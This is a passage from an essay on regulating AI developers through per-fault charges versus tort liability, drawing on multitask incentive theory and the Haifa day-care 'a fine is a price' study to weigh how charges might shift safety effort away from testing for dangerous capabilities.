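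In the formal version, a worker divides a limited amount of attention between tasks, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on another. A worker on a fixed wage is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible mixture. Once the employer pays extra for one task, the worker gives up that extra pay for every hour spent on the other. The example is a homeowner who can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether the builder was careful about details. If the job is worthless without that care, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality, even if punctuality is valuable.

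An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose its safety team has 1,000 hours a month and spends half on reducing invented citations and half on looking for dangerous capabilities. Under a new charge, each extra hour spent on citations saves the company $300. Moving 400 hours to citations would save $120,000 a month, and nobody outside the company would notice that the search for dangerous capabilities had shrunk to 100 hours.

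In the same theory, rewarding a measured task doesn't always draw effort away from the others. If work on the measured task makes the others easier, the reward becomes more attractive. A developer that builds better testing software to avoid the charge could also use it to look for dangerous capabilities. A company, unlike a single worker, can also hire more people. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first job. For AI, a legislature could combine a charge for everyday faults with a separate duty to test for severe ones, so that developers couldn't save money by moving staff between them.

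Weil's proposal has a related weakness. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that liability could lead companies to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the catastrophic risk behind them. This is why his formula gives so much weight to whether the same precautions reduce both.

### Less money for safety, and rivals that don't pay

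A charge might also reduce spending on safety work, by an amount that depends on who ends up paying it. If a developer owes $300 million and passes on 85% to customers, it must cover the other $45 million itself. If safety research gets 5% of its spending and it cuts every budget by the same proportion, safety research loses about $2 million. A developer under pressure might cut safety research first, since it brings in little revenue. Even then the loss can't exceed $45 million, and if customers paid the full charge, safety research would lose almost nothing.

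Competition from developers that don't pay is a bigger concern if the charge is high. Customers might move to models with weaker safeguards, including ones anybody can download. Liability has a similar problem. Weil notes that foreign developers would still be liable for harm they caused in a country with strict rules, but a court may be unable to collect from a company with no assets there. However, people who want help with a biological weapon already have a reason to prefer a model without safeguards, whatever the price.

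### Payment as permission

Developers might also come to see a charge as the price of doing harm. The best-known evidence for this comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late.

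Late arrivals at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but the number stayed high for the remaining four weeks of the study. Late arrivals did not change noticeably at the four centres without a fine.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had limited their lateness partly because they didn't know what would happen if they came late too often. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was paying 10 shekels. Parents may also have begun to see the teacher's extra time as a service they could buy rather than a favour. A very large fine would presumably have kept them punctual.

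The finding may be less general than its fame suggests. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described a similar situation to survey participants recruited online, and those who faced a fine expected to be late less often. When the fine ended, they expected to go back to their original behaviour. However, what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what parents in Haifa did.

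Companies probably respond to charges more as the textbook predicts than parents do, because a manager who already treats every cost as a number feels less guilt that a fine could replace. When Britain taxed sugar, manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks, and there is no sign that paying the tax made them feel entitled to add more.

The parents' other reason, that the fine showed them the worst that could happen, applies to companies too. A developer that now checks citations because it fears an unpredictable lawsuit might check fewer of them if a statute fixed the price at $50 each and ruled out any other claim. Developers would ask for such a clause, since Google obtained a broad waiver of future claims from Breathitt County's school district. If a legislature wants a charge to make developers more careful, it would have to let people sue for larger harms even after the developer has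 paid.
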